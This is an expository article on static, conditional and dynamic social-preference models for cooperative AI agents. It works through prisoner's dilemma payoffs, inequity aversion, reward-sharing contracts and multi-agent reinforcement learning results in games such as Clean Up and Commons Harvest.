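# Agents whose preferences adapt to others: static and dynamic preference models in cooperative AI

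## Static, conditional and dynamic preferences

In economics and game theory, an agent has social preferences if it gives weight to other agents' payoffs, to fairness or to others' conduct. Such an agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, will sometimes give up something to help or hurt another. Models of social preferences differ in whether and how an agent's concern for others can vary. In static models, an agent cares about everyone to the same fixed degree. In conditional models, its concern depends on who the other agent is or how that agent behaves. In dynamic models, the concern itself grows or fades over time, because the agent learns, because selection favours agents of one kind, or because the agents around it influence it.

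### A prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Suppose two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator receives 0. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest.

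The numbers are material payoffs, which are what an agent receives from the game, in money, reward or offspring, before any concern for others is counted. Utility is the quantity an agent acts to maximise. For a selfish agent, utility is the same as material payoff, so it gains by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. When both agents are selfish, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Yet both agents would prefer the 3 each they would get by cooperating to the 1 each they get by defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

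An agent that cares about its partner has a utility that differs from its material payoff. The simplest form, which Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, takes as the starting point for models of this kind, is

utility = own material payoff + λ × the other's material payoff

where λ is the concern weight. A weight of zero is selfish, a positive one altruistic, a negative one spiteful. At λ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting on a cooperator only 4, so the agent cooperates. It also cooperates with a defector, because 0 + 2 exceeds 1 + 0.5. It then goes home with a material payoff of 0 while its partner takes 4.

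The game has one cooperative outcome that both agents can agree on, but many real encounters have several, and the agents want different ones, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out. The forum post *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* adds that results from simple games generalise poorly, and that agents built on language models are highly sensitive to context. The game is useful for comparing preference models, since each transforms the same four numbers differently, but much less useful for forecasting what agents will do elsewhere.

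Such comparisons matter to cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, both human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers machines that cooperate with people or with each other, such as self-driving cars negotiating a lane change, and tools that help people cooperate. Making each machine share human aims does not guarantee cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but either can score 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, and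 in the only equilibrium both agents choose 0.

A machine's concern weight is partly a design decision. Designers can add a term for others' outcomes to the reward an agent learns from, and according to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), such terms change how learning agents end up behaving in social dilemmas. An agent with a weight fixed at 0.5 is easy to predict but also easy to exploit. Letting the weight respond to others' conduct offers some protection, but the agent may misjudge that conduct. If learning can also change the weight, the agent may develop concerns that nobody chose for it.

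### Paul and Marsha

Sobel introduces the competing explanations of unselfish and vengeful behaviour through a senior executive he calls Paul, who lost his job after more than ten years when business turned bad. Paul destroyed vital company documents on his last day and kept sabotaging computer files until he was caught six months later. The sabotage took time, earned him nothing and exposed him to prosecution. His former boss, Marsha, has a practical interest in why he did it.

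If Paul cares only about his own immediate income, the sabotage makes sense only if he gains financially from it, for example because Marsha would rehire him or pay him to stop. Sobel finds this explanation hard to reconcile with the facts.

Perhaps Paul has always put a negative weight on Marsha's wealth. That explains why he wants to harm her, but not the timing. Fear of dismissal may have restrained him while he was employed, but then he would also have turned to sabotage if he had resigned. Or poverty may have increased his ill will, but that explanation holds only if being dismissed left him poorer than resigning would have.

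On a different account, the weight Paul gives Marsha's wealth depends on how he thinks she has treated him. He judged the dismissal unfair, so he gave her wealth less weight and became willing to accept a loss to hurt her. Reciprocity means answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Sobel calls it intrinsic when, as here, the motive is part of the person's preferences.

Reciprocity can also be instrumental, a means to later gain. A selfish but farsighted Paul might punish Marsha because he expects to benefit from doing so. Economists usually model this with repeated games, in which the same agents meet many times and how they act now affects how they are treated later. But Paul's dealings with Marsha are over, so any later gain has to come from third parties, such as friends or future employers.

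The four accounts disagree about which circumstances matter:

| Account of Paul | Sabotage is less likely if | Makes little difference | What Marsha can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, short view | he has no prospect of payment or reinstatement | how fairly she treated him | refuse to buy him off |
| Constant ill will | Marsha visibly loses money herself | how fairly she treated him | combine dismissals with pay cuts |
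| Intrinsic reciprocity | she had no choice, gave warning, or had built up goodwill | his age; whether others learn that he did it | treat employees better while they work for her |
| Instrumental reciprocity | he is old and has few future dealings to protect | severance pay; how many others lost their jobs | change his incentives after he leaves |

Evidence on any of these points can refute a precise version of one account. It seldom refutes the whole family of accounts (Sobel calls rejecting an approach "nearly impossible"), because a determined theorist can amend an account afterwards.

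### Three classes of preference

The Paul who bears constant ill will has static preferences because his concern weight is the same whoever the other agent is and whatever it does. Selfishness is the special case of a weight fixed at zero, so the selfish Paul also has static preferences, however far ahead he looks. The Paul who reciprocates intrinsically has conditional preferences. His weight on Marsha's wealth varies according to a fixed rule that takes account of her type, intentions or behaviour. (A type is the label that fixes an agent's preferences in a model; other agents may or may not be able to observe it.) Preferences are dynamic when the weights or the rules themselves change over time, through learning, selection or social influence. If the dismissal had left Paul bitter towards every later employer, even kind ones, his preferences would have been dynamic.

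The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference between three agents that all start with a concern weight of 0.5. The static agent cooperates with anybody. The conditional agent keeps 0.5 for cooperators and switches to −0.5 for defectors. When it expects its partner to defect, it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from defecting and 0 − 2 = −2 from cooperating, so it defects. It cooperates again with the next cooperator it meets. The dynamic agent lowers its weight towards everyone by 0.1 each time a partner defects on it. After one such defection the weight is 0.4, and the agent still cooperates with a cooperator, because cooperating gives it 4.2 and defecting gives it 4. After two the weight is 0.3 and mutual cooperation gives it only 3.9, so it defects even on partners who would have cooperated.

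Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, draw a similar distinction between state-dependent and endogenous preferences. When preferences are state-dependent, people have a range of motives, from spiteful to generous, and the situation determines which is salient. When preferences are endogenous, experience can change them lastingly. One of the paper's examples could involve either kind. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days, and the commissioner later cancelled holiday bonuses when sick calls over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. In the following year the firemen claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. If the new rule had only made a calculating attitude salient, lifting it should restore the old attendance, but lifting it would probably not be enough if the rule had eroded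 an ethic of service.

Other authors draw the boundary differently. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) separate distributional preferences, which concern who gets how much, from belief-dependent ones such as reciprocity. This division is close to the one between static and conditional preferences. Sobel uses "static" for an agent that maximises income without regard to the long term. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) treats existing models of social preferences as static because their players are in equilibrium from the outset, and a theory as dynamic if players learn their strategies. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), the static assumption is that the people an AI system serves never change what they want.

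*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) uses "static" and "dynamic" in the way most likely to cause confusion here. It trains teams of agents by trial and error. The "static" agents learn a set of weights during training and then apply the same weights in every situation, while the "dynamic" agents recompute the weights at each step from what they observe. In the vocabulary above, the dynamic agents are closer to conditional once training ends. The weights apply to team objectives (the task and the energy it consumes), not to other agents' payoffs. The dynamic agents had the best average score for trade-off quality on all four test tasks, but their lead over the static agents was always smaller than the standard deviation of their own results.

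### Changes of belief and changes of strategy

An agent's behavior can change while its preferences stay the same. Suppose Paul learns that the company's owners forced Marsha to act as she did, and his anger subsides. He now puts more weight on her wealth because he has revised his belief about her intentions, but the rule that sets that weight is the same. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues write that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They argue that preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or without any change in belief that anyone could specify or measure.

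An agent's strategy can respond to others even when its concern for them stays fixed at zero. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose two selfish agents play the game forever, and each values a payoff one round away at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Against tit for tat, always cooperating earns 3 every round, always defecting earns 4 once and then 1 every round after, and alternating, starting with defection, earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Cooperating does at least as well as either alternative when δ is at least 1/3, so two selfish agents can keep cooperating indefinitely. Sobel observes that history in a repeated game influences what players expect of each other but doesn't change their preferences.

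Instrumental and intrinsic reciprocators can act differently when retaliation lowers their own payoff. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that mutual tit for tat is not subgame-perfect, because it relies on some threats that a player would rather not carry out. Suppose a partner who otherwise keeps to tit for tat defects once. If δ exceeds 1/3, the injured player earns more by forgiving the defection and receiving 3 in every later round than by retaliating and then alternating between 4 and 0. A selfish player would therefore forgive, but an intrinsic reciprocator may want revenge for its own sake.

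A selfish player and the conditional agent described above also behave differently at the end of a relationship. In a round that both players know to be the last, the selfish player defects, whereas the conditional agent still cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate. Sobel finds everyday evidence of both behaviors. People often turn selfish when a relationship is ending, but some employees work hard until they retire, and families stand by dying relatives.

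### Rewriting a changing preference as a constant one

A sceptic may doubt that the three classes differ at all. The agent whose weight fell from 0.5 to 0.3 followed a rule of subtracting 0.1 for each defection it suffered. If its utility function ranks combinations of outcome and history of play, its preferences never change. The function can include the other agent's type in the same way. This approach is well established in economics, where George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 for explaining behaviour without appeal to changing tastes. If constant preferences over a rich enough set of things can reproduce any behaviour, no observation could show that an agent's preferences had changed.

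Sobel gives the example of a game in which a proposer offers to split 100 units and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders are more likely to reject 20 units when the proposer could have offered 50 than when the only alternative was to offer 80, as Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found in an experiment that Sobel reports. One can hold the responder's preferences constant by treating an 80–20 split as a different outcome when an equal split was also available. Sobel calls this "logically possible, but hardly useful". A utility function that may depend on anything in the history can fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. Models make predictions by restricting what preferences can depend on. A constant weight on payoffs implies that the unused offer should make no difference to a responder with a clear preference, while a rule about intentions implies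 that it should. Similarly, the model of an agent that loses 0.1 at each defection predicts that the agent will treat its next partner worse after a defection.

Two models with identical weights can have different equilibria. Sobel considers a man and a woman who want to spend an evening together, but he prefers a fight and she prefers the opera. If both go to the fight, he gets 2 and she gets 1. If both go to the opera, he gets 1 and she gets 2. If they go to different events, both get 0. Each puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff if they coordinate and −0.8 if they do not. Suppose both expect him to go to the fight and her to go to the opera. If his weight reflects his opinion of her intentions, it remains −0.8 while he considers joining her. Joining her is then worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so he goes to the fight. If his weight instead reflects the kind of man his own choice makes him, joining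 her changes it to 0.8 and is worth 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, so he goes to the opera. Going to different events is therefore an equilibrium in the model of intentions but not in the model of identity.

The constant version also hides when preferences change. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* notes that theories of how preferences evolve typically assume that strategies reach equilibrium before preferences change. The paper relaxes this assumption to study how the players' learning horizon affects the result. When choosing partners, an agent with constant preferences over whole histories would take into account that it will care less about a partner who defects, while an agent whose weight on a partner falls after each defection might not anticipate that change.

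When an agent's preferences change, anyone judging the outcome must decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues ask whether an AI system should act in the interest of a person's current, past or future self. For the dynamic agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the answer can change which action is better. By its original weight of 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting on one, 4.5 against 4. By its weight after two defections, defecting is better, 4 against 3.9. Anyone acting on this agent's behalf would have to choose between those rankings. Whoever writes a single utility function over histories makes the same choice in writing it.

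## Agents with a fixed degree of concern for others

The simplest static model, linear altruism, is the utility formula given earlier with λ held constant. The prisoner's dilemma shows how large λ must be to change an agent's choice. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning better against either action, when 3λ > 1, or λ > 1/3. Below 1/3 defection is dominant, and at exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent.

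A weight below the threshold has no effect on behaviour. To an agent with λ = 0.2, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 and defecting on a cooperator 4, so two such agents defect and earn 1 each, just as selfish agents would. A designer who raised λ slowly from zero would see nothing happen until it passed 1/3, and then both agents would switch at once. (All this assumes that λ multiplies the other's material payoff. If it multiplied the other's utility, the two utilities would refer to each other.)

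Social psychologists describe the same trade-off as an angle, which they call social value orientation. In the version that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses, the agent values

cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × average payoff of the others

so that φ = 0° is selfish and φ = 45° gives equal weight to both parts. With two agents only the ratio of the weights matters, and λ is the tangent of φ. The threshold of 1/3 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, and λ = 0.5 to about 27°. In larger groups the angle can mislead, because it applies to the others' average. An agent at 45° in a group of seven gives each of the other six only a sixth of the weight it gives itself.

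### Aversion to inequality

Linear altruism with a positive λ cannot explain why responders reject low offers, as some did in the experiment on splitting 100 units, because rejection hurts both sides. The textbook chapter *Distribution* therefore turns to inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled in 1999:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead)

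A gap that does not apply counts as zero. Usually α is larger than β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. A responder with α = 0.5 who is offered x dollars out of 10, with x below 5, values acceptance at x − 0.5 × (10 − 2x), or 2x − 5, and so rejects anything under $2.50. The same dislike of being behind can make an agent destructive. Offered either 0 for itself and 1 for the other, or 1 for itself and 5 for the other, it takes the first, giving up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 4.

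Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's version of the model, which the chapter also sets out, puts one weight on the other's payoff when the agent is ahead and a different weight when it is behind. The agent is selfish if both weights are zero, altruistic if both are positive, and status-seeking if both are negative. An inequity-averse agent has a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind. Its preferences are still static, because the weight depends only on who ends up with more, not on who the other is or what it intended. A responder of this kind would treat an offer of 20 out of 100 the same way whether or not the proposer could have offered 50, unlike the people in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment.

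In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with α = β = 0.5 prefers to match its partner's action. If it defects while its partner cooperates, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0, so the outcome is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 to it, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If it cooperates while its partner defects, the payoffs are reversed and the outcome is worth 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2, less than the 1 from mutual defection.

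| Agent | Both cooperate | It defects on a cooperator | It cooperates with a defector | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | defect |
| Linear altruist, λ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | defect |
| Linear altruist, λ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | cooperate |
| Inequity-averse, α = β = 0.5 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | match the partner |

Whether the agent cooperates with a known cooperator depends only on β, and β = 1/4 is enough. No value of α makes it cooperate with a known defector, so it is much harder to exploit than the altruist. However, two inequity-averse agents have two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect because each expects the other to. With α = β = 0.5, an agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to cooperate. If α rises to 1, the threshold rises to 83%.

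### Sharing rewards by contract

A concern weight changes how an agent values payoffs and leaves the payoffs themselves alone. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose moving the payoffs instead. Under reward exchange, every agent agrees in advance to keep a share s of whatever it earns and to divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each ends up with

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards

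With two agents, a selfish agent under this contract behaves like a linear altruist with λ = (1 − s)/s. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the highest s at which cooperation becomes dominant. Their examples include the same prisoner's dilemma, whose level is 3/4. If each agent keeps 3/4 of its payoff and gives 1/4 to the other, a lone defector keeps 3 of its 4, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. An s of 3/4 corresponds to λ = 1/3, the linear altruist's threshold.

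A contract binds both agents, whereas an agent that builds in concern for others binds only itself. Suppose a selfish agent installed λ = 0.5 in itself while its partner stayed selfish. It would start cooperating, and its material payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Willis and colleagues therefore doubt that independent, self-interested agents would adopt built-in concern. Under a contract with s = 2/3, which produces the same weight, both agents have a reason to cooperate, and both payoffs rise from 1 to 3. If one agent defected, it would keep about 2.67, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator would receive 1.33. The contract requires a reward that the agents value equally and can transfer, and some means of enforcement, such as a court or a computer program that carries out the transfer automatically.

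Counting a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is dominant is a demanding standard. In the stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, so selfish agents already have a cooperative equilibrium. Yet the version that Willis and colleagues analyse has a self-interest level of 2/3, lower than that of the prisoner's dilemma, because the contract must also make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that expects its partner to defect. Playing the game a known, finite number of times does not relax the requirement. Nothing follows the last round, so cooperation must be worthwhile in that round alone, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

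Larger groups generally have lower self-interest levels. In one three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting still gives the defector 1, and cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two. Each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff and must give 1/5 to each partner. The weight on each partner's payoff is still 1/3 of the weight on the agent's own, but the agent has more partners to give to. In another version, the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next. The level is again 3/5 if each player divides what it gives up equally between the other two. If each player gives only to the neighbour whose action affects it, all three can keep 3/4.

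### Measuring the threshold in larger games

In most tasks, "cooperate" and "defect" are whole ways of behaving, so a table of payoffs doesn't give the threshold. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents in Markov games, which unfold over many steps and whose state changes with the players' actions. In Commons Harvest, seven agents move around a map and pick apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, which earns the cleaner nothing.

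The agents learned by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. Training started with one agent alone on the map and gradually added the others, and each agent kept all the reward it earned. The agents therefore learned to play the game selfishly. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but with five or more the harvest collapsed. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any s. This is a hard test because the agents start out selfish, so they must share enough reward to change their behaviour.

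In Commons Harvest, the average total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, and did not rise further as s fell. In Clean Up, it rose from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25. The self-interest level therefore lies between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Both are far below 3/4, mainly because each agent shares with six others. Relative to an agent's weight on itself, a weight of 0.4 on each other agent was enough in Commons Harvest, but 1/3 was not. In Clean Up, 0.5 was enough, but 0.4 was not. By that measure, neither game is much harder than the prisoner's dilemma.

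These estimates are rough, since they rest on five training runs per setting and the Clean Up result depends on a lenient test. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25 had a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant because the cut-off was 0.1. At the usual 0.05, the estimate would move up a step. The benchmark was also the best behaviour the agents happened to learn, which was not always the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone gathered more than all seven did together at any s, so the group would have gained if six had stayed out of the way and received their shares of the seventh's reward. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had never met others, the group learned to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Less sharing may therefore be needed to keep agents from becoming selfish than to make selfish agents cooperate.

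In both games, agents did best at the estimated level of sharing, ahead of agents that shared more by splitting everything equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that under an equal split an agent has trouble telling what its own actions contributed. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange slightly reduced the total reward. The agents could eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody and make more green mushrooms grow. Eating green mushrooms is better in the long run even for a selfish agent, but the benefit arrives so late that agents trained without the gradual build-up never discovered it. A higher concern weight does not solve this learning problem, because the agents already had enough reason to choose green.

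### Learning agents with built-in concern

Researchers had been building fixed preferences into learning agents for some years before that. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion. Rewards in these games arrive at different moments, so comparing them at a single step is a poor way to tell who is ahead. The agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and subtracted the Fehr–Schmidt penalties from their own reward. Disliking being ahead leads an agent to take its turn at cleaning, while the penalty for being behind gives it a reason to punish those who take too much by firing a beam at them. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different social value orientations and compared mixed populations with uniform ones. Willis and colleagues summarise the result as some evidence that mixed populations achieve more equal payoffs.

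Altruism and fairness can also go into one formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used

utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on oneself and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. For Clean Up they chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with those values would get about 0.01 from defecting on a cooperator, against 3 from mutual cooperation. It would get 0.67 from cooperating with a defector, against 1 from mutual defection. Although it gives more weight to the other than to itself, it still refuses to be exploited, because it dislikes a 4–0 split in either direction.

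The experiment trained ten pairs of agents with each kind of preference in a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning tool failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten pairs with the combined preference and in two of the ten inequity-averse pairs. In every pair of selfish agents, and in every pair that valued both rewards equally, one agent did all the cleaning. The total reward per step was 0.31 with the combined preference, 0.18 with equal weights, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfishness. When Wei and colleagues varied the parameters separately, more altruism made the agents clean more, while more fairness left the total amount of cleaning about the same but spread it more evenly. With too much altruism, meaning a very low weight on an agent's own reward, one agent again did most of the work for the other. The combined preference also did best in a harvesting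 game, but that comparison is weak evidence because it used a single random seed.

All these methods give each agent the others' rewards, which are rarely available outside a simulation. Car manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to share their cars' rewards with each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* does not give agents this information. Each agent learns from its own experience what earns a reward, watches what the others do, and estimates their rewards as what it would have earned in their place. An agent that knows an apple is worth 1 adds 1 to its estimate for another agent whenever it sees that agent eat an apple. The agent then uses this estimate in an ordinary social preference, either as part of its reward or as a factor in how strongly each action is reinforced. The agents still need to see everyone's observations and actions during training.

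The clearest test is Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish learners never pull it and earn nothing. Both purely benevolent and inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17 using only their own estimates. Some agents with a social value orientation reached about half that total, because tuning had set the weight on their social preference too low and pulling the lever still counted as a loss for them.

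In Clean Up with five agents, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards had the highest total, 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. All five had identical preferences, so the inequality did not result from a selfish partner. An agent that values only the total has no reason to avoid doing all the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents that relied on their own estimates produced about 12% less, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. A contract can instead compensate the agent that cleans. In the 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, but it received a share of everybody else's.

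*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* retested the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues (2018), and they did poorly. In Clean Up, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. Under a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating. In Commons Harvest, where a hit from the beam carries a penalty of 50, the group's total reward was −1,935 because agents almost stopped harvesting or shot at each other. Adding an estimate of each agent's likely future reward corrected the misjudgement of cleaners. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimate was wrong so often that inequity aversion failed. Inequity aversion depends on comparing agents, so an agent with poor information can see a gap where there is none. Simple benevolence kept working, provided it changed how strongly actions were reinforced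 and not the reward itself.

The method is most accurate when the same events reward everyone. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples at 2 instead of 1, the others could not know it. The agents still cooperated and earned about as much in total as agents that saw the true rewards. But the group did not leave more apples for those who valued them more, whether the agents used estimated or true rewards.

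### Exploitation, coordination and belief

A linear altruist above the threshold cooperates with everybody, so a selfish partner can take 4 and leave it with 0 every round. Cooperating is still the altruist's best choice given its preferences, and the partner has no reason to change. Neither Wei and colleagues nor *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested their agents against selfish partners they had not trained with. Both trained agents among others with the same kind of preference, so good results there don't show how an altruist fares among agents with different preferences.

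When a selfish agent exploits an altruist in this game, the outcome is unfair, but their combined earnings are 4, compared with 2 for two selfish agents and 6 for two altruists. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore prefer an exploited altruist to a second selfish agent, although the altruist's owner might prefer the selfish agent.

In other games, concern for others can lower total welfare. Corts, in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), argues that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have. For example, two firms that exchange files in an old format might each consider moving to a better one. If both move, each earns 3, and if both stay, each earns 2. If only one moves, it earns 2.5 and the other earns 0. Selfish firms both move, because each earns more by moving whatever the other does. But a firm with λ = 0.5 will stay if it expects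 the other to stay, since moving would raise its own earnings by 0.5 and reduce the other's by 2. Two such firms can therefore both keep the old format, even though each would earn more if both moved.

Corts also claims that agents who care about others, but less than about themselves, can end up with a lower total than selfish agents even without a coordination problem. This might happen, for example, when one agent can rescue another. If an agent is careful, it earns 3 and its neighbour earns 4. If it is careless, it earns 0 and the neighbour earns 4, unless the neighbour rescues it, in which case the agent earns 4 and the neighbour 2.5. A selfish neighbour would not rescue it, so a selfish agent is careful and the total is 7. If both have λ = 0.5, the neighbour does rescue, and the agent, knowing this, prefers to be careless (5.25 against 5). The total falls to 6.5 because the neighbour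 cares enough to help, but the agent does not care enough about the neighbour's loss to avoid relying on that help. With λ = 1, the agent gives the neighbour's loss full weight and is careful again.

Beliefs cause trouble too. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist's threshold is 1/3 whatever it expects its partner to do, but this is a peculiarity of those numbers. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the general rule. Write T for the payoff of a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. An agent that gives its partner a probability q of cooperating will cooperate if λ is at least

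(P − S + qK) / (T − P − qK), where K = (T − R) − (P − S)

K is the temptation to exploit a cooperator minus the loss from being exploited. In the running game both are 1, so K is zero and an agent's choice doesn't depend on q, the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. If a lone cooperator loses 2 instead, an agent needs a λ of at least 2/3 to cooperate with someone sure to defect, but only 1/4 to cooperate with someone sure to cooperate. Two agents with λ = 0.5 will then cooperate if each thinks the other is at least 1/3 likely to do so, and defect if each thinks it less likely. The same payoffs and the same concern for each other can therefore lead to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

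Hashidate shows that this can also happen when agents don't know each other's weights. With payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, and weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does. The equilibrium without cooperation is fragile in this example. If agents expect even 10% of the others to cooperate, then 14% will find it worthwhile, which justifies a higher expectation, and so on until everyone cooperates. When temptation is the stronger force, an agent needs more concern for others to resist exploiting a partner who is likely to cooperate, and there is only one equilibrium in which all agents use the same rule.

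Hashidate concludes that agents' beliefs about one another matter more for cooperation than the strength of their altruism, but this is too strong as a general statement. In the modified game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, an agent with λ above 2/3 always cooperates and one with λ below 1/4 never does, so beliefs matter only when λ is between these values. The paper also argues that agents who distrust their own beliefs will tend to be pessimistic, and that too little confidence can prevent cooperation that their beliefs would otherwise support. Hashidate acknowledges that this argument relies on an approximation, a simplified rule that ignores how the partner would respond in equilibrium.

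Experiments with people fit the idea of a threshold reasonably well. Hashidate cites a study by Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini in which a lone defector received 7, a lone cooperator 1 and two defectors 2 each. As the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. Over the same range, the weight a player must place on the other's payoff to cooperate with a sure cooperator falls from 2 to 0.2. If people differ in their weights, more of them should pass the threshold at each step. The result does not favour linear altruism over competing models, because an inequity-averse player would also find cooperation easier as the reward rose.

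### One designer for all the agents

The strongest argument for fixed weights applies where a single designer controls every agent, as with a company's fleet of warehouse robots. There are no selfish outsiders to exploit them, and it doesn't matter whether a self-interested agent would adopt concern for others, because the designer makes that choice. The designer can give each agent access to the others' rewards, estimate the threshold by training at several weights, and set the weight somewhat above it. These agents also can't start a cycle of retaliation by misjudging one another's intentions, because they don't judge intentions at all. Even the lopsided division of labour in Clean Up may be harmless if the same company owns the robot that cleans and the robots that harvest.

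Predictability can also benefit agents with different owners, if others can see how much weight an agent gives to their payoffs. *Distribution* describes an investor, Linda, who can put $10 into Marco's company, where it becomes $30. Marco can keep all of it or give Linda half. If Marco is selfish, Linda will not invest and he gets nothing. If she knows that he gives her payoff three times the weight of his own whenever he is ahead, she invests and both receive $15.

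A shared designer still has to deal with coordination. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents that jointly provide a service, an agent that undercuts its partner by one quality level gains 1 and takes 3 from its partner, the same ratio as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the weight λ is above 1/3, neither agent wants to undercut, and both choosing the top quality of 7 becomes an equilibrium. Both choosing any lower level, including 0, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that raises its quality alone loses 2 and gives its partner 2, which is worthwhile only if λ is at least 1. A designer who sets λ = 0.5 must therefore also make sure that both agents start at 7.

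## Agents that care about each other's satisfaction

A linear altruist values its partner's material payoff. But people who care about a friend usually want the friend to be content, and the friend's contentment may depend partly on their own. A model of this kind of care applies the concern weight to the partner's utility instead of the partner's material payoff. If both agents have such preferences, each agent's utility depends on the other's, and therefore on itself.

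Let x1 and x2 be the two material payoffs, a the weight agent 1 puts on agent 2's utility, and b the weight agent 2 puts on agent 1's:

U1 = x1 + aU2

U2 = x2 + bU1

Substituting the second line into the first gives U1 = x1 + ax2 + abU1. The last term is agent 1's own utility, reflected back through agent 2's concern for it. Moving that term to the left and dividing by 1 − ab gives

U1 = (x1 + ax2) / (1 − ab)

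and, by the same steps, U2 = (x2 + bx1) / (1 − ab).

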